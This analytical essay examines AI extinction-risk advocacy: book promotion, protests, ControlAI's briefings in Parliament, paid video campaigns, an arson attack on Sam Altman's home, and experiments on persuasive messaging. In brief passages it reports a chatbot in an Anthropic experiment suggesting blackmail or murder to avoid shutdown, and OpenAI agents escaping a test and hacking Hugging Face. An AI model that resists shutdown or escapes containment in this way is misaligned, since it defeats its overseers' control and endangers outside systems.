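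Supporters helped with the launch. *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an appeal to effective altruists, said that American preorders counted most toward the bestseller lists and that bulk orders of more than about 50 copies might count against the book. It also asked people to buy only copies that someone would read. The book reached number seven on The New York Times' combined nonfiction list and number eight for hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, where one reader wondered what the rank meant given how few Amazon reviews the book had. Because the list ranks books by a single week's sales, early orders from a committed following can raise a book's rank considerably, so the rank is weak evidence of how many people outside that following bought it.

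According to MIRI (2025), journalists' reactions were polarized, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. People as different as Yoshua Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon endorsed it. Interviews with the authors drew millions of views. Several members of Congress, whom MIRI did not name, told the organization that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI acknowledged that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence.

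The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI spent about $7.1 million on all its work in 2025 and expected to spend around $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and a matching fund added $1.6 million, well short of the $6 million target. It also reports two later gifts, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who also funds Coefficient Giving. MIRI still depended on a few rich people for most of its new money, even though it had turned to the public.

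### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Bannon and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, did not sign this statement.

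The FLI statement was almost as short as that sentence but called for much more. It was easier to defend than FLI's 2023 letter because it had no six-month deadline and did not use GPT-4 as a threshold. It also put the burden of proof on the companies, since most experts would have to agree before anyone could lift the ban. MIRI wanted a ban whether or not most experts agreed to one.

The vagueness that helped FLI collect signatures would cause problems in a law. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would count as strong. People who expect a safe design within five years can sign it alongside people who never want superintelligence, and the two groups would come into conflict only when somebody proposed lifting the ban.

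### Marches and hunger strikes

PauseAI, which began in 2023, organizes legal protests for an international pause in AI development, but turnout has been small. An organizer said in early 2025 that its San Francisco protests had stayed at around 25 to 40 people, though the group had spread to more cities. A year later, roughly 300 people marched in London, its largest crowd yet.

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* argues that PauseAI started too early, using a model in which people join a protest once they see enough others there. Suppose 30 people will march whatever happens, 20 more will join once they see 30, and another 50 will join once they see 50. The crowd grows to 100. But if everyone beyond the first 30 waits to see at least 200, the crowd stays at 30 however often it marches. The essay recommends informing the public before trying to set off such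 a cascade, so that people don't first hear about the issue from protesters who seem fringe.

The organizer replied that small protests are the only way to get big ones. Another reader, who had been involved in protests in Germany over internet freedom and a railway station in Stuttgart, remembered no long series of small protests beforehand. A third said the railway protesters could draw on decades of environmental campaigning. If he is right, PauseAI may be laying groundwork that will become useful after a later shock, but its attendance figures can't show this yet.

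Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has a different explanation for the low turnout. According to Transformer, she said on a podcast that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In March 2026 she and Soares spoke at Stop the AI Race, a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Estimates of the crowd ranged from a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

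Its organizer, Michaël Trazzi, had spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025 because he thought one-day protests were too easy to ignore. Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic, demanding a meeting with Dario Amodei, and stopped without an answer when his body began to fail.

Reichstadter belongs to Stop AI, a separate, more confrontational group whose members break the law nonviolently. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, blockaded OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025. About 20 supporters came to a press conference before her trial, but Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) noted that no other outlet had sent a reporter in response to the group's press release. She drew more attention when she went to jail that August, and IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) called her the first person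 jailed for an anti-AI protest.

### ControlAI's briefings in Parliament

ControlAI relies on meetings. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* calls for writing policies against superintelligence, then informing every relevant person in a democracy, from legislators to journalists, and asking each to take a public position. In late 2024 the group began writing to British politicians, although it had no contacts in Parliament. By May 5, 2026, it had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed its statement.

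These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), which lgonza wrote with a co-author. Both belong to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They estimate that about three staff did the British work and that, among briefed politicians who had not already backed the campaign, nearly half then signed. That rate is high, but politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation.

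ControlAI ranked among the fastest in a comparison with eight other British campaigns. But its 125 signatories include members of the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, while some of the other campaigns counted only members of the House of Commons (MPs). The last column of this table counts only MPs.

| Campaign | Signatures | Time | All politicians per year | MPs per year |
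|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge, a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth, a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI has won over MPs no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the other two campaigns. It had a harder start, because hardly any British politicians had heard of superintelligence, while they already knew about climate change and the European Union. The result is impressive for three people, but it doesn't support the claim that ControlAI is among the fastest campaigns in recent British politics.

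The statement the politicians signed says that scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. The signatories asked the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI, but did not call for a ban.

ControlAI also gives the public tools for writing to their representatives. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, reported in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used them to send over 160,000 messages. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 of the emails. lgonza and their co-author credit these with five to ten signatures, though meetings were far more effective.

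Most of the signatories are not ministers, the group AI companies concentrate on. Government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies, compared with about one with ControlAI. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office. The campaign has led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026, 11 MPs backed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister shut down data centers in an AI emergency. One of them, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has since introduced a bill written by ControlAI that would make developing superintelligence a crime. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

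### Paying for attention

ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew far fewer views. Its videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A single video that ControlAI paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. Viewers already trusted those creators, and YouTube was already recommending them.

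Other groups have done the same. FLI set up a digital media program in 2025, planned to spend $100,000 a month on it, and has since funded 30 projects. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators, including one who used to make videos about romance novels. The fellowship lasts eight weeks, and 60% of what fellows post must be about AI's effects on society.

At a Frame event in Berkeley, Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, described his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Then he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to draw 10 million views. If more frightening titles get more clicks, creators have a reason to pick the most frightening detail in a paper, even if it isn't the most important one.

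In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Abramovitch tried to work out what such attention costs. He calculated the minutes watched by multiplying a channel's views by the length of its videos and the share that people watch. He weighted these minutes by how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message and how much he agrees with that message, then divided by the cost, including the creator's time.

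For example, Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of videos by Robert Miles, one of the first people to make videos about AI safety, and that the videos had cost about $1 million over ten years. That is roughly 32 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 because several people told him that the videos had helped lead them into AI safety careers. With the other two weights set to 1, the result is about 380 weighted minutes per dollar. The table compares this with two other ways to buy attention, and with Miles's result if his audience had a weight of 4, as Abramovitch gave the channel Rational Animations.

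| | Minutes per dollar | Audience weight | Weighted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles's videos | 32 | 12 | 380 |
| The same videos with a lower weight | 32 | 4 | 126 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Miles's videos cost about a quarter as much per minute as a Super Bowl advertisement before any weights are applied. With the weights, they look 16 times as cost-effective. Most of the difference comes from Abramovitch's opinion of the audiences.

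The data were uncertain too. One creator replied that Abramovitch had underestimated the minutes people spent on his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated their cost, and that his own score should be 389 instead of 18. The creator also said that people watched about 12% of his most popular podcasts, while Abramovitch had assumed a third. Abramovitch asked for corrections and did not think his estimate should cause large changes in funding. But Mox, which hosts AI safety projects in San Francisco, argued for a paid fellowship for 20 creators by telling applicants that it would get 120 minutes of attention for each dollar it spent.

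Minutes watched measure exposure, the lowest step on the way to changing policy. One fan who watches for 1,000 minutes counts as much as 100 newcomers who watch for ten minutes each, and the total doesn't distinguish viewers who already agreed from those who changed their minds. Viewers may also understand an argument and still reject it. Hank Green, the science presenter behind SciShow, took ControlAI's sponsorship and interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his own channel. He had heard far more of the case than most of his viewers, but said he still leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

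Abramovitch's figures are also averages over everything a channel has made, while a donor needs to know what additional funding would achieve. A popular creator might have made a similar video without the money, and a beginner with the same grant might attract no viewers. ControlAI could learn more by surveying a random sample of a creator's subscribers before and after a sponsored video, and comparing them with subscribers of a similar channel that didn't run one.

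### Would a mass movement help?

Anton Leicht, the field's most prominent critic of a mass movement, thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He expects a movement that takes up everyone's complaints about AI to become an "omnicause" and drop extinction from its demands. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, similarly feared that a broad alliance would fill up with passionate people who misunderstood the problem, and gave the dispute over how much water data centers use as an example.

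Some evidence already supports this fear. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), she said success would mean official recognition of the threat from superintelligence, but also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. Britain could do both if it invested in specialized systems. But a minister who wanted to please her could announce the money and put off the restrictions.

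Advocacy groups have also had problems with their own spokespeople. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of a podcast on which he said people ought to respond to the race between AI companies by burning down their laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned of the risk.

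Sherman now runs his own group and is one of the most vocal supporters of a broad movement. He wants advocates to approach parents worried about their children and neighbors angry about data centers, and he accuses the specialists who object of making no progress. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case and that organized voters will shape them. If people who worry about extinction stay out of politics, he says, Congress will leave their concerns out. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Supporters of a broad movement take this to mean that people worried about existential risk need allies. Leicht could reply that allies with other priorities will give up on existential risk in exchange for what they want more.

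Some supporters of public campaigns also claimed that there was little left to gain from persuading elites. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* argued in 2025 that nearly every official and researcher had already made up their mind. This was an overstatement, since Miotti reported that his staff at ControlAI often met lawmakers who had never heard of the risks from superintelligence and left the meeting as supporters. The Trump administration did reverse much of what earlier lobbying had won, which is a good reason to seek voters' support for the next set of rules. But ControlAI got its clearest results by talking to politicians one at a time, so its record is a poor reason to give up on officials.

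People on both sides worry about polarization. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US said that climate change had become a partisan issue in the United States and that his group had to avoid this "at all costs". So far the movement has drawn support from both the left and the right. Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders all endorsed a recent declaration on AI that called for "Keeping Humans In Charge". Much of their common ground is dislike of the AI companies, and FLI's new allies don't necessarily share its fear of extinction. Merve Hickok, who leads a non-profit that works on fairness in AI, thinks the money on each side is already dividing policymakers into those who embrace AI safety and those who push back against it, and that this is hurting work on civil rights.

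Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against the slave trade, in which a small group combined work in Parliament with popular support. That campaign took 20 years to win its first ban, in 1807, and PauseAI's supporters doubt they have that long.

### The attack on Altman's house

At about 3:40 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Guards put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson, and with federal firearms and explosives offenses. Police found a text on him that attacked AI executives and described humanity's extinction as near, according to court documents described in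 Topky's *Útok na šéfa OpenAI*, a Slovak report based on the Associated Press.

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's online community in 2024, according to Fanpage's Italian article *Il manifesto di Moreno-Gama, il ragazzo che voleva fermare l'IA*. He reportedly posted 34 messages on its public Discord server. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one from December 2025, in which he wrote that midnight was near and that it was "time to actually act". A moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence. After the attack, PauseAI removed him from the server and condemned what he had done, saying that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". An account in his name on the newsletter site Substack had also posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

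None of this shows that PauseAI encouraged him. Anyone could join the server, and he posted only 34 messages in about two years. The influence of the movement's message is harder to judge. Transformer argued that climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without inspiring this kind of violence, and that an organized movement gives angry people something better to do. But millions of people share the blame for climate change, whereas MIRI warns that a handful of companies are about to kill everyone, and it's easy to find out who runs them. Even if the warning is true, this gives advocates a special duty to speak clearly against violence.

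Opponents quickly used the attack against the movement. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed it on the rhetoric of "doomers", a label already in use by super PACs opposed to regulation. Leicht had warned of something like this in 2025, writing that protesters could discredit the experts beside them. Many strangers online cheered the attacker on, which also hurt a group trying to look responsible.

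There is no good measurement of how the attack affected the movement's standing. Nobody seems to have polled the public about PauseAI before and after it, and in July people also had OpenAI's agents to talk about. The movement's allies did not visibly desert it, though. Berger was still campaigning with ControlAI at the end of July, with more than 125 politicians supporting her. In November, the consumer group Public Citizen and The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, sued five AI companies in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

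## What experiments show about changing people's minds

MIRI wants to tell the public plainly that superintelligence would kill everyone, while many other campaigners would rather begin with AI's effects on jobs and children. YouTube view counts and protest turnout can't show which approach is more persuasive. Experiments might, but the first tests of messages about AI and extinction showed each message to few people and had no comparison group.

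### Before and after an article

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch advocacy group, ran before-and-after studies in December 2022 and April 2023. For the December study, it recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it in that time. Each then read or watched one of ten news items about the danger, with 50 people per item, and answered the same questions again.

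The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Four in ten participants named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. That share ranged from 26% to 64% across individual items. Participants' support for military involvement in AI did not rise.

In April the group tested seven items on 350 Americans and added a question asking how concerned they were, from 0 to 10. The figures below are approximate.

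| Item | Named AI or moved it up | Rise in average extinction estimate (points) | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Yudkowsky's article in TIME | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Barten and Yampolskiy's article in TIME | not given | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | 30% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | 30% | 8 | 0.7 |

The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that people respond more to outlets they trust. Over 80% of participants shown an item from *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or TIME had some trust in that outlet, compared with about 58% for Fox News. The two TIME articles count against this explanation. Yudkowsky's produced the largest rise in estimates, while the one by Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy produced one of the smallest. Much of the ranking may also be due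 to chance. With only 50 people per item, two equally effective items could differ by about 20 percentage points by chance, and the gap between *The Economist* and Fox News was 22 points.

Even the overall rise is hard to interpret. People who have just read about AI wiping out humanity will easily think of it when asked, minutes later, what could wipe out humanity. Some will also guess which answer the researchers hope for. The Observatory had no comparison group that read an article on something else, so it couldn't measure either effect.

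In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson randomly gave 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives, one of four short texts about AI risk. After a few minutes' reading, 79% said they were more concerned. But he didn't ask how concerned they had been before, only whether the reading had affected their concern, and he offered three answers for "more", one for "no change" and one for "less". Everyone read a warning, so he could only compare the four texts with one another. A story about people gradually losing control of AI did best, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

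### Arguments with objections attached

AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asked ordinary Americans to estimate how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, both before and after they read an argument. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* covers the four polls, which had about 570 participants, 500 of them in the main one.

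The arguments were short chains of claims, which AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out in full. In one, people build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare. The systems are competent enough to gain power, so AI ends up controlling the future. One listed objection is that AI may not tend to have bad goals.

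In the first poll, participants saw such objections below each argument. Afterward, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many who lowered their estimates had nevertheless called the argument fairly compelling. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose overall. The comparison is rough because the first poll was tiny and different people took the later ones.

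In the main poll, which included no objections, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. AI Impacts gives the average rise as "about 1.3%", which probably means percentage points, since the answers were percentages. If it means 1.3% of the average answer, which was 24%, the rise was only 0.3 points. Either way, it was much smaller than the 6.8 points in the Observatory's first study, where people read or watched whole news items.

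Some of the changes in people's answers were probably noise. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because they couldn't find the same spot again. People who chose from a set of ranges started with lower estimates, possibly because options such as "under 1%" made a low answer seem more acceptable.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which was introduced to participants as a reason AI might threaten humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Of the 11 texts, it ranked third worst at raising estimates but third best in how compelling participants found it. Campaigners who choose messages by asking people which ones they find compelling may therefore choose ineffective ones.

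The least persuasive argument was the appeal to expert opinion, which advocates use often. One reader of the results suggested that it reassured many participants, because the text gave 5% as an example of the chance experts assign to extinction and the median participant had already said 11%.

### An evening at Harvard

Soares's audience at Harvard in March 2026 also heard objections. For instance, Kestin asked him whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Yet the audience's average estimate of the risk rose by 6.4 points. One possible reason is that Soares could reply to the objections, whereas in AI Impacts' first poll they came last.

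Kestin and Soares also asked people how much they had known about the subject before that day. The groups responded very differently.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

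The percentages in this table represent very few people, since 60% of the newcomers is nine and 20% of the experts is two. Advocates could read the table as proof that their case works on anyone who hasn't heard it yet, and skeptics could say that it works only on people who know too little to resist it, but the small numbers make it weak evidence for either conclusion.

The newcomers were also unusual, so their response is weak evidence of how people who would never have come would react. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only one person in the matched sample had heard nothing about the subject before.

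People selected themselves a second time when they decided whether to fill in the later survey. Of the 129 who answered beforehand, 40 did not answer again. If none of those 40 changed their opinion, the average rise across all 129 was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Nobody knows what they thought afterward, but bored or annoyed listeners had less reason to stay and answer.

People's wish to please a speaker could produce the same pattern as real persuasion. A person without a settled view is more likely to be convinced by a confident speaker, and also more likely to give the answer the speaker seems to want. Anonymous polling reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only at the end, after an hour of discussion that might have made some people feel less expert than when they arrived.

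On their question about the CAIS sentence, agreement started so high that it had little room to rise, which is called a ceiling effect. Before the event, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterward 96% did. Only about six people did not agree beforehand, so the small rise is not evidence that the event failed. The share who agreed strongly had more room to grow, and it rose from 73% to 85%.

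None of the experts raised their estimate of the risk, probably because they had already heard the arguments. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the result, because familiarity made no significant difference to people's answers beforehand. A single reading also did little to change the views of AI researchers in Field's survey.

### Jobs and children, or extinction?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, from the Seismic Foundation and two partner organizations, makes the fullest case against leading with extinction. It argues that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. It also argues that a slogan as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book gets attention but then triggers people's defenses. The paper acknowledges that it takes these ideas from research on other subjects and does not test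 them directly on messages about AI.

In October 2025, they did test which messages people preferred, by having 1,063 Americans compare 18 of them, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can give every message a high mark.

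Messages about jobs scored best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, those about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking is good evidence of what Americans would rather hear about, but it doesn't show that any message changed a belief or led anyone to act. AI Impacts' music argument is a reason not to assume that a text people call compelling will change their minds. Three messages are also a small sample of everything an advocate could say about extinction. One badly received line, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled the mental health theme well below average. The winning theme also had a weakness. People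 in Seismic's own focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the remedy, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

In a much larger experiment on the jobs theme, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician about automation and AI, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

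| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement clearly increased demand for government action, but it did not make people more willing to sign any of three petitions, including one that matched its message. Support for regulation, redistribution and training rose only slightly, and by about as much after the optimistic statement as after the pessimistic one. Warnings about jobs may score well in a preference test without making people more willing to act.

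Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) is more encouraging for supporters of the jobs theme. The firm, which works for Democrats, combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In the firm's example, a speaker predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and promises everyone who loses one a new job, free health care and protection from losing their home. These promises may account for much of the appeal, and people who vote for Democrats because of them don't necessarily want to restrain AI companies.

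### What each message could win

MIRI states the extinction risk plainly because it wants legislators to understand why a halt is necessary, and that reason holds even if another message is more popular. Someone who worries about her job may want retraining or a tax on robots, but has no particular reason to want a ban on superintelligence.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* answers that the same laws can serve both purposes. After a teenager's suicide, for instance, a legislature might require companies to test chatbots before release, accept outside audits and pay for the harm they cause. Regulators could later use these powers against more dangerous systems. The authors compare this to how separate campaigns about dirty air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They accept that politicians could instead pass only age limits to satisfy worried parents.

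Focus groups in summer 2026 offer some support for this answer. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to a script. In the first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to the general idea of more regulation.

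None of the six would stop a company from building superintelligence, though. A group that wants safety tests can probably succeed without convincing anyone about extinction. A group seeking a ban could also try to win support on other grounds, but that support may be shallow. In a poll for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57% of voters preferred banning a local data center to having one built under no AI-specific rules, but 38% preferred the ban when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. If voters think about superintelligence the same way, opponents of a ban could weaken support for it by offering regulation instead.

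Convincing people that AI could cause extinction doesn't guarantee political pressure either. In a poll of 3,008 American voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Almost everyone who thought extinction likely had other priorities. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason for rejecting the statement, mentioned by just over a third of those who did, was that other problems, particularly climate change, were more important.

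Campaigners can warn about both catastrophe and present harms, since reading about catastrophe did not reliably make Hoes and Gilardi's participants less worried about present harms.

### A real incident to point to

Nuclear weapons are a possible counterexample to the theory that people can't engage with their own extinction. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that the danger was not abstract to viewers, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If this is right, talk of an AI catastrophe might become more persuasive once people have an actual event to connect it to.

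In Engagious's July sessions, the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. By the August sessions, more had come out about how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, so the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of the attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. A catastrophe they might have dismissed as fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

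The firm calls the effect "sizable" but gives no number, and the attack was not the only change. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced a weak line about AI making people dumber with one about AI being dehumanizing. Different groups of people may also have been more receptive. Focus groups are useful for finding out why a message fails, but they are too small and varied to measure how much better another one works.

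Still, the result fits AI Impacts' finding that expert opinion was the least effective argument. But Wilson's text about worried experts did about as well as his other three, so it is unclear whether quoting authorities is less persuasive than other arguments. The Hugging Face story also does not show that AI could cause extinction. A listener can believe all of it and still think engineers will fix the problem.

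Engagious also played participants a script by a fictional techno-optimist. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and did not believe that AI would solve its own energy problem. A well-funded opponent would presumably write a more persuasive script. Message tests usually leave out opposing arguments, but these can matter a lot, as they did for the 21 people who lowered their estimates after reading AI Impacts' objections.

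### Lasting effects and real signatures

Most of these researchers took their last measurements within minutes of the message. Battiston and colleagues returned to 2,991 of their participants about two months later and found no remaining difference between people who had read the optimistic, balanced or pessimistic statement and those who had read nothing. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, giving participants other things to think about.

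Persuasion doesn't always fade this completely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. If the pessimistic statement about jobs had lasted equally well, 2.4 to 2.8 of its 6.7 points would have remained. An effect that small could easily have gone undetected, because the follow-up had roughly 750 people per group and chance alone could produce a gap of about five points. The two-month result therefore rules out a large lasting effect but not a modest one.

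The effect of a jobs speech may also fade faster than that of a conversation. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research in which messages that gave people new information had longer-lasting effects than messages that only brought a subject to mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that talking with an AI model also initially moved people 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. ControlAI's meetings with politicians and Soares's exchange with his audience may have a similar advantage over an article, though nobody has tested this for AI risk.

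Battiston and colleagues also measured whether participants would sign a petition on Change.org. Across the whole experiment, 43% said they would, but when given a link at the end of the survey, about 3% of all participants signed. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, which called for both promoting AI and protecting workers, and 36% chose the pessimistic one.

The researchers could not connect signatures to the statements people had read, so they can't tell whether the pessimistic speech led more people to sign. Even with that link, they would have needed a very large sample. Raising the share who sign from 3% to 4% would be a great success for a campaign, but by the usual standards an experiment needs about 5,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Comparing an extinction message, a jobs message and an unrelated text would take almost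 16,000 participants, and more if the researchers also wanted to find out who was still active a month later.

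## How public opinion moved from 2022 to 2026, and what moved it

In December 2022, 7% of Americans in a small online survey listed AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. In a 2026 survey, 34% did. Both figures come from the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which covers five surveys with the same open question. Anyone who wrote "AI", "robots" or "computers" counted as aware of the risk, but "technology" was considered too vague.

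| Survey | Share who named AI | What had happened since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | (ChatGPT came out on November 30) |
| April 2023 | 12% | GPT-4, the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article in TIME |
| April 2024 | 15% | The CAIS sentence, Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit |
| December 2025 | 24% | Better models, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the call for a ban on superintelligence |
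| Summer 2026 | 34% | AI agents attack outside computer systems |

The Observatory questioned about 300 people each time, so chance could have shifted every figure by several points. The standard error of the difference between the last two surveys is the square root of (0.24 × 0.76 / 300) + (0.34 × 0.66 / 300), or about 3.7 percentage points. With the usual margin of about two standard errors on either side, the last rise was probably between 3 and 17 points, with 10 as the best estimate. Chance could easily explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the total rise of 27 points.

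The Observatory also thinks awareness is now growing faster than in the previous two years, but the evidence for this is weaker. Awareness grew by about 5 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025. At that pace, it would have reached about 28% by late summer 2026. The Observatory found 34%, but with samples this small, the six-point difference could be due to chance.

"34% of the US public" also claims too much. The Observatory recruits its participants on Prolific, and people who take paid online surveys may follow AI more closely than other Americans do. It acknowledges that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and it does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. The change over time is more reliable than any single figure, as long as the mix of people on Prolific has not changed much.

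Rethink Priorities got its British estimate of 9% by asking almost the same question in summer 2024. It also used Prolific, but it surveyed 1,452 people and weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, past vote and other traits. A few months earlier, the Observatory had found 15% in the United States. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Americans may hear more about AI, or the Observatory's method may produce figures that are too high. If the method explains the entire gap and has inflated every survey in the same proportion, the true American figure for 2026 would be about 20%.

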